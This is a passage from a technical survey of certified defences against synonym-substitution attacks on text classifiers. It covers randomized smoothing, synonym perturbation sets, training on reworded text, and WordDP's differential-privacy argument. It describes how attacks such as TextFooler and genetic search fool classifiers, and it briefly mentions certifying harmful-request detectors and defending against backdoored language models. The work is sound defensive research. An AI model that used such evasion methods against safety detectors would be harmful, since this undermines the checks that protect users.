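Suppose there are two labels and the true lead on the attacked text is 0.02, so that 51% of all possible copies get the correct label. In a sample of 5,000 copies, the number of correct votes averages 2,550, with a standard deviation of about 35. The wrong label wins if fewer than 2,500 votes are correct, which happens in about 8% of samples. With only 100 copies, the vote is little better than a coin toss.

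Cohen and colleagues let the system abstain. Their prediction procedure returns the leading label only if a statistical test shows that the lead is unlikely to be a fluke. With the test set at 1%, the system returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's at most 1% of the time. But they warn that an attacker can make it abstain very often by finding a text on which the lead is tiny. For a true lead of 0.02, the normal approximation gives these figures:

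| Copies drawn | Simple majority is wrong | With abstention, correct label | With abstention, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 1% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 2% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 12% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 28% | 72% |
| 50,000 | under 0.001% | 97% | 3% |

Abstention helps if a person can review the undecided cases, but it also serves an attacker who only wants to cause delays. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin instead. For example, a defender could issue certificates only when Δ is at least 0.1. If each vote used 1,000 copies, the wrong label would then win fewer than one vote in 1,000.

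An attacker who keeps refining candidate texts will eventually find one where the wrong label wins the vote by chance, so a single lost vote doesn't refute a certificate. To refute it, the attacker would need a statistically significant lead for the wrong label. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) makes the same point about a reported attack on certified image classifiers.

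An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly may still need only one wrong vote. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies such attackers. If each vote is correct with probability p, N votes are all correct with probability p^N. An 8% chance of error per vote therefore becomes a 57% chance of at least one error in ten attempts.

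The proposed remedy is to fix the random seed, so that the same input always gets the same noise and the same answer. On CIFAR-10 photographs, smoothing with fixed noise was more robust to repeated submissions than smoothing with fresh noise at every sample size tested. Fixing the noise did not reduce robustness to an attack that uses gradients, once the system voted over five or more copies.

With a fixed seed, an attacker can still search for a different rewording on which the vote is wrong. A large margin also makes this unlikely to succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, a text with a true lead of at least Δ loses a two-label vote over n copies with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2). Multiplying this by the number of permitted rewordings gives an upper limit on the probability that any of them loses. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the seed, as long as the defender picked it at random.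 For a review with 10³¹ variants and a Δ of 0.1, about 15,200 copies lower the limit to 1%. For the worked example, where Δ was 0.57, fewer than 500 copies would be enough for the same number of variants.

### How many words may change

Ye and colleagues set R to the length of the text, so their certificates hold however many words the attacker swaps. A certificate with a smaller R is easier to get, but it covers at most R swaps. For example, if 50 words in a long review have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest have no synonyms, q_X is 0.059 when the attacker may change three words. When the attacker may change all 50, q_X is 0.636, which rules out a certificate. With a vote share of 0.93 for the correct label, the test passes for any R up to 27.

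Certificates limited to a few word swaps, such as three, miss many of the known attacks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, report that TextFooler changed about nine words per item in news items averaging 39 words. The attack that Jia and colleagues ran on one film review needed 15 changes, including those that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

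A small R is more reasonable when the attacker can use any word. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify programs that detect harmful requests against an attacker who can replace tokens (words or pieces of words) with any others. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the certificates cover 2.02 replacements on average. Such a certificate is neither stronger nor weaker than one for synonyms with R equal to the text length, because each covers texts that the other doesn't.

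### Do the listed swaps keep the meaning?

Ye and colleagues expect every text in S_X to mean the same as X to a human reader, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The synonym lists that researchers use contain many doubtful pairs. Jia and colleagues' illustration replaces "best" with "better", but "one of the better films this year" is weaker praise than "one of the best". Chiang and Lee show a news item in which the TextFooler attack changed "Singapore" to "Malaysia" and "arthritis" to "bursitis", which is a different disease.

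Such pairs are common in the raw lists. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors and compared them with WordNet. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms of the word as used in its sentence. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and the other 27.22 were none of these. WordNet is a strict standard, and a similarity cut-off of 0.8 would remove many of the more distant neighbours.

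However, a cut-off does little to remove synonyms that have the wrong sense. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" when a travel agent recommends staying at home, but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong one, and it scored 0.627, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Other forms of the same word tended to score higher than real synonyms, so a stricter cut-off would be more likely to keep "recommends" than "commend".

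If a listed swap changes the correct label, a certificate that covers the swap guarantees a mistake. For example, a program that sorts news by country should give different labels to two reports that are identical except that one says "Singapore" and the other says "Malaysia". If the report about Singapore has a certificate that covers this swap, both reports get the same label, so at least one label is wrong. Certified accuracy doesn't include the error, because the test set has a label only for the original report.

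## How do the synonym lists and their size decide what can be certified?

The word lists alone determine q_X, so they limit what anyone can certify, however good the classifier is. Ye and colleagues build both the synonym sets and the perturbation sets from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors.

### From word vectors to synonym sets

Raw GloVe vectors make poor synonym lists because they place many antonyms close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". With lists like these, a classifier that distinguished "an expensive hotel" from "an inexpensive hotel" could never be certified on either phrase.

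Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to agree with a dictionary. Mrkšić and colleagues took 31,828 pairs of synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and 12,802 pairs of antonyms from PPDB and WordNet. They define the distance between two vectors as d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v). The procedure then looks for new vectors that make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

- Each antonym pair costs max(0, 1 − d), which reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles.
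- Each synonym pair costs d, which reaches zero only when the two vectors point the same way.
- Each pair that started out close together, at a distance of 0.2 or less, costs whatever distance it has gained. This penalty preserves what the original vectors had captured about words that are in neither list.

The adjustment takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" had dropped out of the top five for "expensive", and the only neighbours left for "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". Mrkšić and colleagues measured the improvement with SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between GloVe and the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Most of the gain came from antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised the correlation to 0.52, while PPDB's synonyms alone raised it to 0.46.

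A correlation of 0.58 still leaves many errors. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC", which are related but not synonyms. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that the procedure pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart regardless of where this leaves them relative to other words. A word that moves away from its antonym could therefore end up next to an unrelated word.

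Ye and colleagues also apply a second correction, from *All-but-the-Top* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2017), which subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one and then removes the few directions that dominate the collection. To see why the average is subtracted, suppose it is (3, 0, 0), and two unrelated words have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/10, well above any usual cut-off, but all of it comes from the part that every word shares. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose similarity is 0.

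After both corrections, Ye and colleagues put every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to x into the synonym set S_x.

### From synonym sets to perturbation sets

To build the defender's sets, Ye and colleagues treat the synonym pairs as links in a network. Two words belong to the same group if a chain of links of any length connects them. The perturbation set P_x contains the K words in x's group most similar to x, including x itself, or the whole group if it has fewer than K words. K is 100 unless stated otherwise.

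Under this rule, only words in groups larger than K can lower the certificate. In a group of at most K words, every word has the same perturbation set, so every overlap is 1. Swapping one of these words for another in its group doesn't change the smoothed classifier's output, because the original and the altered text produce the same copies with the same probabilities. A word with no synonyms can't lower the certificate either, since the attacker can't change it.

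K therefore ranges between two extremes. With K = 1, each copy is identical to the text, the smoothed classifier is f, and any word with a synonym has an overlap of 0. With K as large as the largest group, all overlaps are 1, and the smoothed classifier cannot distinguish any two words in a group. Jia and colleagues considered the second extreme as a defence in its own right, with a single vector for each group, but rejected it because it would lose too much information. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 were connected into one group by chains of synonyms, 24,389 had no neighbours, and the remaining 6,500 or so (13%) were in smaller groups.

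Those figures don't apply directly to Ye and colleagues' lists, because Jia and colleagues cap the number of neighbours per word and their script for finding groups counts a link in either direction as a link in both. A cut-off of 0.8 will produce different groups, but any such network can have one very large group, because a single link is enough to join two smaller ones.

### A small network

Take six invented word vectors that lie in a plane, so that an angle describes each of them. With a cut-off of 0.8, two words are synonyms if their angles differ by less than about 37 degrees. This gives a chain:

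superb – great – good – decent – fair – mediocre

| Word | Angle | Synonyms | Overlap, K = 3 | Overlap, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0° | great | 1 | 1 |
| great | 30° | superb, good | 2/3 | 1 |
| good | 55° | great, decent | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| decent | 90° | good, fair | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| fair | 120° | decent, mediocre | 2/3 | 1 |
| mediocre | 155° | fair | 1 | 1 |

For K = 3, the perturbation set of "good" contains "good", "great" and "decent", and the set of "decent" contains "decent", "fair" and "good". These sets share two of their three words, as do the sets of "good" and "great", so the overlap of "good" is 2/3. For K = 5, each set leaves out only the most distant word. The set of "good" leaves out "mediocre" and the set of "decent" leaves out "superb", so they share four of their five words.

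Now suppose the texts are two-word reviews such as "superb film", where "film" and "movie" form a group of their own and add nothing to q_X. Suppose also that the base classifier f uses only the adjective, and labels "superb", "great" and "good" positive and the other three adjectives negative. With two labels, a review is certified if the winning label's vote share minus q_X is more than one half.

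With K = 2, none of the six reviews passes. "Superb film" has a unanimous vote, but half of its copies disappear when the attacker writes "great", and 1 − 1/2 is not more than one half. With K = 3, four of the six pass. "Good film" and "decent film" fail, as they should, because they are one swap apart and the smoothed classifier gives them different labels. With K = 5, the same four pass, but the votes are split 60 to 40, since the copies of "superb film" include "decent film" and "fair film". With K = 6, every review draws on the same six adjectives, so the overlaps are perfect, but every vote is a tie and the classifier is useless.

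The attacker's cut-off matters as much as K. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.85, synonyms must lie within about 32 degrees of each other, and the chain splits into three groups: superb, great and good; decent and fair; and mediocre alone. With K = 3, all the overlaps are then 1, all the votes are unanimous, and all six reviews get certificates. The classifier is the same, but the attacker can no longer make the two swaps that linked the groups.

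A real network showed a similar effect, though it was certified with interval bounds instead of voting. According to Jia and colleagues' notes on their code, their convolutional network is certified on about 66% of development reviews if the attacker may use every listed neighbour, and on 72.5% of a sample of 1,000 if a language model first rules out improbable swaps. Certified accuracies are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same lists.

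### How overlaps compound in a long text

A film review has many more words than these toy texts, and the overlaps multiply. Take the best case for the defender, in which all 5,000 copies get the correct label. The lead is 1, and with two labels the sampling correction is 0.046, so a certificate requires

1 − 2q_X − 0.046 > 0, or q_X < 0.477

The product of the overlaps must therefore stay above 0.523. A single word with an overlap of one half is enough to prevent a certificate. For higher overlaps, this is the largest number of such words that a text can contain if the attacker may change all of them and the remaining words cost nothing:

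| Overlap of each word | Unanimous vote | 93% of copies correct | 80% of copies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.98 | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 64 | 51 | 32 |

IMDB reviews average about 215 words. If every word in a review of that length had an overlap of 0.99, the product of the overlaps would be 0.115, so q_X would be 0.885 and no vote could be large enough to certify the review. Most words in a certified review must have an overlap of exactly 1.

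In a group larger than K, the overlap is the number of shared words divided by K, so the highest value below 1 is 1 − 1/K. For K = 100 this is 0.99, so a review with 65 or more words whose overlap is below 1 can't get a certificate from 5,000 copies. For K = 20 the highest value is 0.95, and 12 such words are enough to rule out a certificate.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless certified 65.58% of IMDB reviews with K = 20. If they multiplied the overlaps of all the words, as their theorem requires when the attacker may change every word, about two thirds of the reviews had at most 12 words that reduced the product. This suggests their attacker had far fewer options than Jia and colleagues'. The median review has 10³¹ variants under Jia and colleagues' lists, with at most nine options per word, so at least half of the reviews have 33 or more words that the attacker can change. Some of the difference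 could also come from neighbouring words in large groups that happen to share all of their 20 nearest words.

Words that the attacker can't change also help because they appear unaltered in every copy, so a classifier that relies on them will have large majorities. Jia and colleagues noticed the same incentive in their own method. Their lists contain no swaps for words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, and a network could be certified by basing its answers on those words. They call this "not a valid robustness strategy in general", and they deleted all such words from the reviews before giving them to the network. One of the reviews they print gives its film "4/10", a score that reveals the label and has no synonyms. A network that relies on the score can be correctly certified, but the certificate is little evidence that it can handle synonyms.

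### How large should the perturbation sets be?

Ye and colleagues varied K for a word-level convolutional network on IMDB. In the table below, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered reviews that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. The last column gives the largest number of words with an overlap below 1 that a certificate allows, even with a unanimous vote. It is calculated from the step size 1 − 1/K.

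| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points | Most words below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 | 12 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 | 32 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 | 64 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 | 161 |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 | 647 |

As K grows, certified accuracy rises and then falls, as it did in the toy network. Between K = 20 and K = 100, certified accuracy rises by 15.58 points, while clean accuracy falls by only 0.38. Over this range, more groups fit entirely inside the perturbation sets, and in the larger groups two neighbouring words tend to share more of their sets. The added words are still close enough in meaning for the network to classify the substituted copies.

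Raising K above 100 gains little from better overlaps. The smoothed classifier certifies 92% of the reviews it labels correctly at K = 100, and 96% at K = 1000. But at K = 1000 the copies are so garbled that it labels only two thirds of the reviews correctly, when random guessing would get half right. This limits certified accuracy, which can never exceed clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues rejected merging whole groups because of much the same loss of information, although even K = 1000 is well short of a full merger if the largest group has many thousands of words.

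Larger sets can also lower the overlap between two words' sets. In the toy network, "great" and "good" have identical sets for K = 2 (each holds just these two words), but for K = 3 their sets share two words out of three. The rise in the table is an average over many words, and the theory doesn't guarantee it for any particular text.

It is uncertain which K gives the highest certified accuracy. With 1,250 test reviews, a certified accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the results for K = 100 and K = 250 differ by only 1.18 points. The best K could easily be 150 or 200. Ye and colleagues also use the highest of the five results, 81.16%, as their main result for this network, which biases it slightly upward if they chose K on the same reviews.

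The best K probably also depends on the length of the text. If every word in a ten-word headline had an overlap of 0.95, q_X would be only 0.401, so K = 20 might be enough and would keep the copies closer to the original. Ye and colleagues report the experiment only for this network on IMDB. They use K = 100 by default for the other classifiers and for Amazon product reviews.

### Chains that drift, and words with several senses

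If a synonym set contains a bad word, such as "Malaysia" for "Singapore", the certificate includes an unwanted guarantee that this substitution won't change the prediction. If the bad word is only in the perturbation set P_x, the certificate is still sound, because the theorem requires only that the perturbation sets have equal sizes and known overlaps. The proof would hold even if the defender filled these sets with random words, but the perturbed copies would be harder to classify.

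Long chains put unsuitable words into the perturbation sets, because the two ends of a chain can differ widely in meaning. In a group of more than 100 words, the limit of K = 100 keeps the most distant ones out. Counter-fitting also helps here, since it pushes the vectors of known antonyms towards right angles and so moves them down the ranking. In a smaller group, the limit removes no words. Under the default setting, the six adjectives above would therefore all share one perturbation set, and "superb film" and "mediocre film" would necessarily get the same label. Small groups don't weaken the proof, but they can reduce accuracy if they contain words that the classifier needs to tell apart.

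Ambiguous words make the chains worse. GloVe has one vector for each spelling, so a word with two meanings can be close to synonyms of both. "Fair" can mean "just", and "just" can mean "only", so a chain could lead from "a fair film" to "an only film". An ambiguous word can thus join unrelated groups. The merged group is more likely to exceed K, which lowers overlaps, and its members are worse replacements.

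The attacker gets wrong-sense swaps as well. Jia and colleagues print a random selection of the genetic attack's successes. One changes "catch phrases" to "captures phrases", another changes "the worst writing" to "the toughest writing", and a third replaces "bad" with "wicked", which can mean "excellent" in some dialects. If a defender's lists contain such pairs, part of q_X has to cover texts that no sensible attacker would send.

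The proof assumes that the perturbation set P_x depends only on the word x, so a word the attacker leaves alone keeps its set and has an overlap of 1. Using the sentence to work out each word's sense, with a separate synonym list for each sense, would violate this assumption. Changing one word could then change the sets of its neighbours, and the defender would have to include their overlaps in the product too.

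A synonym list built from WordNet wouldn't need counter-fitting, because WordNet's editors grouped words by sense and listed antonyms separately. But texts don't come with marked senses, and once a defender pools all the senses of a spelling, words like "fair" and "just" connect separate groups again. If the senses were marked and the attacker could only swap words within one sense, each WordNet entry would be a closed group and nearly all overlaps would be 1. WordNet also doesn't rank the words in a group by similarity, so a defender who needs the K nearest words in a large group would still have to rank them using vectors.

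Judging by Chiang and Lee's comparison, WordNet lists would be much shorter too. Fewer links would leave more words without synonyms, make the groups smaller and make certification easier, but the certificates would give no guarantee against an attacker who takes replacements from word vectors, as TextFooler does. Mrkšić and colleagues combined the two kinds of source when they built their vectors. They used WordNet for its antonyms, which were the most useful part, and left out its synonyms.

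Ye and colleagues describe their construction as a heuristic that may not be optimal. An obvious weakness is that the hundredth-nearest word in a perturbation set is as likely to be drawn as the original word. Later methods draw closer words more often.

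## How is the base classifier trained on reworded text?

The proof works for any base classifier f, but a certificate requires f to give the same label to a large majority of the reworded copies, which are unlike any text that people write. If a review contains 50 words with perturbation sets of 100 words each, about 60% of its copies have all 50 replaced. Many replacements also don't fit the sentence. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) print a news item in which random synonym substitution changed "puts users at risk" to "blue users at risk". Ordinary training text doesn't contain such sentences. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about images, noting that pictures with strong Gaussian noise hardly overlap with natural pictures, so ordinary training doesn't prepare a network to label them correctly.

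Every wrong vote reduces the margin. With two labels and a q_X of 0.3, a review gets a certificate if f labels 90% of its copies correctly. If f labels only 75% correctly, the correct label still wins the vote, but the review gets no certificate.

How badly a classifier trained only on unaltered text votes on reworded copies depends on the replacements. Wang, Xiong and He had existing classifiers vote over 25 reworded copies without further training, and accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed, falling from 92.1% to 91.3% for a convolutional network on news items and rising from 91.9% to 92.1% for BERT on IMDB. But their synonym lists were short, with WordNet's synonyms and at most six neighbours from word vectors, and they never replaced the most common words. Accuracy after a vote also doesn't show how close the vote was. The average share of votes for the correct label equals the accuracy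 on a single random copy, averaged over many texts. In their tests on news items, this was clearly lower than the accuracy after ten or more votes.

Random word substitutions reduce accuracy far more than synonym substitutions. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), the smoothed accuracy of a classifier for text and images fell from 100% without noise to 75.7% at a text corruption rate of 10%, and to 3.8% at 50%. Substitutions from sets of 100 near-synonyms presumably reduce accuracy more than synonyms but less than random words.

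### The training loop

Ye and colleagues train f on the kind of text it will have to vote on. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of labelled texts from the training set.
2. Replace every word x with a word drawn uniformly from P_x, and keep the text's label.
3. Compute the loss on the reworded texts, and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce it.

Training draws new substitutions at every step, so in ten epochs (passes through the training set) the network trains on ten wordings of each review and rarely on the original. Ten is a tiny sample of a review's possible wordings, but the network learns about each word from the whole training set. If "superb" occurs 1,000 times in the reviews and has a perturbation set of 100 words, each of those words appears in its place about 100 times over ten epochs.

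Ye and colleagues trained for 10 epochs on IMDB and 20 on the Amazon reviews, and they trained the IBP models for 60 and 100 epochs, respectively. These counts don't translate directly into running time, because an IBP step also computes bounds.

With BERT, they trained only the top layer, which turns BERT's features into a label. This training can give less weight to the features on which "superb" and "terrific" differ, but it can't change how BERT represents either word. If the top layer is linear and takes the 768 features of BERT's base version, it has 1,538 parameters for two labels, out of about 110 million in the whole model. They still certified more IMDB reviews with BERT than with the convolutional network, which suggests that most swaps barely change the features that matter for the label.

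Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) present WordDP, a certification method, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*. They first train its classifier on the original texts for several epochs, until it performs reasonably well. Then they switch to reworded texts, drawing one random neighbour for each training text. A neighbour is a text that the attacker could produce with at most L swaps, so when L is small, the reworded texts stay much closer to the originals than those of Ye and colleagues.

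When the noise is strong, training can work much better if it starts from a model already trained with a little noise. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on IMDB with heavy Gaussian noise added to the word vectors, a method they use against inserted words. Accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but it reached 84% when they started from a model trained with light noise. They didn't use this warm start for synonym swaps, so its value there is unknown.

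For synonyms, Text-CRS trains directly on text whose words are swapped for others from sets of 50, 100 or 250 words. It freezes the embedding layer, which supplies the word vectors, and tunes the layers above it. This lets far more of the network adapt than training only the top layer of BERT, and it keeps the vectors of synonyms as close together as they were before training.

### Why the usual loss is a sensible target

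Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for one text is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Reducing this loss does not obviously increase the number of votes for the correct label, because each vote depends only on which label has the highest probability.

Cohen and colleagues give a two-step justification for training on noisy copies. They want to maximise the sum, over the training examples, of the logarithm of the correct label's vote share. Since gradient descent can't work with all-or-nothing votes, they first replace each vote with the probability p. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The average logarithm of p is the negative of the cross-entropy, so reducing the cross-entropy on noisy copies raises a lower bound on the approximate goal. Zhou, Zheng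 and colleagues (2020) make the same argument for text in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*.

A shorter argument avoids the approximation. If f gives a copy the wrong label, that label has at least as much probability as the correct one. The two can't add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss on that copy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The loss on the other copies is never negative. The average loss is therefore at least 0.693 times the share of wrong votes, which gives

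1 − g(X, y) ≤ (expected cross-entropy on the copies of X) / ln 2

With any number of labels, a loss of 0.05 allows at most 7.2% wrong votes, so the correct label gets at least about 93% of the votes.

If the average loss over a test set is 0.05, the average vote share is at least 0.93, but single texts can do much worse. With two labels and a q_X of 0.145, as in the worked certificate, a text fails once 35.5% of its votes are wrong. At most a fifth of the test texts can have that many wrong votes, because the average share of wrong votes is at most 7.2%. The loss has to be measured on texts that the network did not train on, because a network can memorise its training texts.

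A high loss, however, doesn't mean that the votes are bad. If f gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every copy, the loss is 0.105 and the bound guarantees a vote share of only 0.85, but the actual share is 1. Cross-entropy also includes texts that no training could help, such as those with q_X above one half. Cohen and colleagues suspect that training the base classifier to maximise certified accuracy directly would work better.

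### What a larger K does to the training data

A larger K puts more distant words into a text while its label stays the same, so the training data become less informative. The chain of six adjectives from the previous section shows how. Suppose the training set contains each of the six two-word reviews equally often, and that "superb", "great" and "good" are positive and the other three negative. After random rewording, this is how often a review containing each adjective has a positive label:

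| Adjective in the reworded review | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| great | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| good | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| decent | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| fair | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| mediocre | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

With K = 3, a classifier can still learn the right label for every adjective, and it would label 89% of the copies correctly. With K = 5, four of the six adjectives occur equally often under both labels. In the earlier example, four reviews could be certified with K = 5, assuming an f that labels all six adjectives correctly. But training on these copies does not favor that f over one that mislabels some of those four adjectives.

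In a real review, the classifier can use other words, such as those that never change and those in groups whose members all suggest the same label. As K grows, fewer groups meet that condition, which probably contributed to the poor accuracy that Ye and colleagues measured at K = 1000.

The defender could train with one K and vote with another. Cohen and colleagues tested the equivalent for images by varying the training noise while keeping the voting noise fixed. Certified accuracy was highest when the two matched, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. If text behaves the same way, a defender who can't match the synonym sets exactly should make the training sets larger than the voting sets.

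### Mixing synonyms instead of swapping them

Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) replaces each word's vector with a random blend of its synonyms' vectors. The blending weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, if "good", "great" and "fine" have the toy vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the blend is (0.92, 0.20), which is not the vector of any actual word. When the distribution's parameter α is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so the blend amounts to a random swap, while a very large α brings the blend close to the plain average of the vectors.

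DNE also tunes the word vectors, unlike Ye and colleagues' BERT and Text-CRS. Each training step moves the vectors of all the words in a blend, in proportion to their weights, so synonyms tend to move together. With a swap, the step moves only the vector of the word drawn, and Zhou and colleagues argue that synonyms then drift apart.

In training, DNE also includes synonyms of synonyms in the blends, at less than half the usual weight, because if an attacker replaces x with x′, the system will blend the synonyms of x′, some of which are not synonyms of x. The training also nudges the blending weights several times in the direction that increases the loss, and adds each resulting text to the training data. To classify a text, DNE averages the network's probabilities over 16 random blends, giving more weight to confident predictions, but it offers no certificate of robustness.

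As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues used plain random swaps both in training and in prediction. These are the accuracies of a convolutional network on IMDB, where "genetic" is the genetic algorithm described earlier:

| Method | No attack | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.2% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Random swaps | 88.9% | 27.2% | 13.3% |
| DNE | 87.9% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

Random swaps did poorly here, but the baseline drew replacements only from the word's own synonyms, based on eight nearest neighbours, rather than from larger perturbation sets. The result is therefore not a test of Ye and colleagues' method. With small sets, an attacker can replace most of the copies that the network was trained to handle.

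### How much comes from training and how much from voting?

Ye and colleagues write that one could train the base classifier f in the standard way, and that training it on reworded text improves the result. But they report no certified accuracy for an f trained only on the original text, so one can't tell from their results how many of the certificates depend on training with reworded text.

Zhou and colleagues did remove the parts of DNE one at a time, though they measured accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy:

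| Part removed | No attack | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Synonyms of synonyms | 86.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
| Training against worst-case blends | 87.8% | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Moving synonyms' vectors together | 86.2% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| Averaging over several blends | 85.8% | 79.6% | 66.0% |

The averaging contributed least. But Wang, Xiong and He found a large benefit from voting alone. Their convolutional network for news items had only ordinary training, and voting raised its accuracy under a genetic attack from 43.6% to 83.3%, even though the attacker could query the voting system. They suggest that the random votes make the attack program's search harder. If so, part of the gain may come from that rather than from larger majorities, and only larger majorities would produce more certificates. Certifying the same network twice with the same word lists,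 once trained on the original text and once on reworded text, would show how much the training adds.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses noise in fine-tuning, but to defend against backdoors planted in a language model before the user fine-tunes it. It adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test inputs, and its guarantee compares the result with a model trained on clean data. The guarantee therefore covers the noisy fine-tuning, unlike the guarantee in Ye and colleagues' method.

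## How does WordDP use differential privacy, and does its proof hold?

WordDP, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, also classifies many reworded copies of a text, but its proof uses differential privacy instead of overlaps. Differential privacy is a body of mathematics for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Computing certificates this way takes little computation, because the defender doesn't have to compare word lists. However, the proof assumes that the original text and the attacked text have the same set of reworded copies. This assumption is usually false, and when it is, a certificate can be wrong.

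### A sentence as a database

Suppose a hospital publishes statistics about its patients. Someone who already knows every record but one might be able to work out the last one from an exact figure. A differentially private procedure adds enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. Formally, a random procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

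Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

For ε = 0.1, no probability can grow by more than a factor of 1.11, and for ε = 1 the limit is 2.72. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually makes the answers less accurate.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, saw that a robust classifier needs much the same property, since a small change to the input should not change the output much. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. It adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network. Any calculation on the output of a differentially private procedure is also differentially private, so the guarantee also covers the final scores, however complicated the remaining layers are. On ImageNet, PixelDP reached a certified accuracy of 60% against changes of size 0.1, but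 its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

In WordDP, the sentence is the database and each word is a record. Two sentences are neighbours if they differ by at most L synonym swaps, where L corresponds to R in the earlier sections. WordDP uses randomness only when it labels a text, to limit how much the choice between synonyms can affect the label. It doesn't protect anybody's privacy, and Wang and colleagues stress that it gives no protection to the training data. *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023), whose own method does protect training data, draws the same distinction.

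### From a privacy bound to a stable label

PixelDP and WordDP average the base classifier's confidence scores instead of counting votes. F(X, c) is the average score of label c over the random copies of X. If the procedure is ε-differentially private, F(X, c) can't change by more than a factor of e^ε either. Lecuyer and colleagues prove this by writing the average of a score between 0 and 1 as the area under the curve Pr(score > t), for t from 0 to 1. Differential privacy limits how much the curve's height can change at every t, so the same limit applies to the area.

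For a text X, a permitted rewording X′, the leading label c and any other label i, this gives

F(X′, c) ≥ F(X, c) / e^ε

F(X′, i) ≤ e^ε · F(X, i)

The leading label may lose one factor of e^ε and its rival may gain another. It is sure to stay ahead if, for every other label i,

F(X, c) > e^(2ε) · F(X, i)

With two labels the scores add up to 1, so the leading score must exceed e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)). For ε = 1 that is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88. This is stricter than necessary, since a leading score above 0.816 is enough to keep the other label's score after the attack, which is at most e × (1 − leading score), below one half.

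The number of swaps L doesn't appear in WordDP's condition. In PixelDP, the size of the attack affects the condition through the noise. If the defender adds Laplace noise, which has a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak, directly to the pixels, its standard deviation has to be √2 · L/ε, where L is now the total change over all pixels. If the attack doubles in size and the noise stays the same, ε doubles and the required ratio rises from e^(2ε) to e^(4ε). In WordDP, the defender chooses ε freely, and it stays the same whether the attacker may swap one word or 40. This is suspicious, because protecting against 40 swaps should require more noise or a higher ratio than protecting against one.

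### The exponential mechanism

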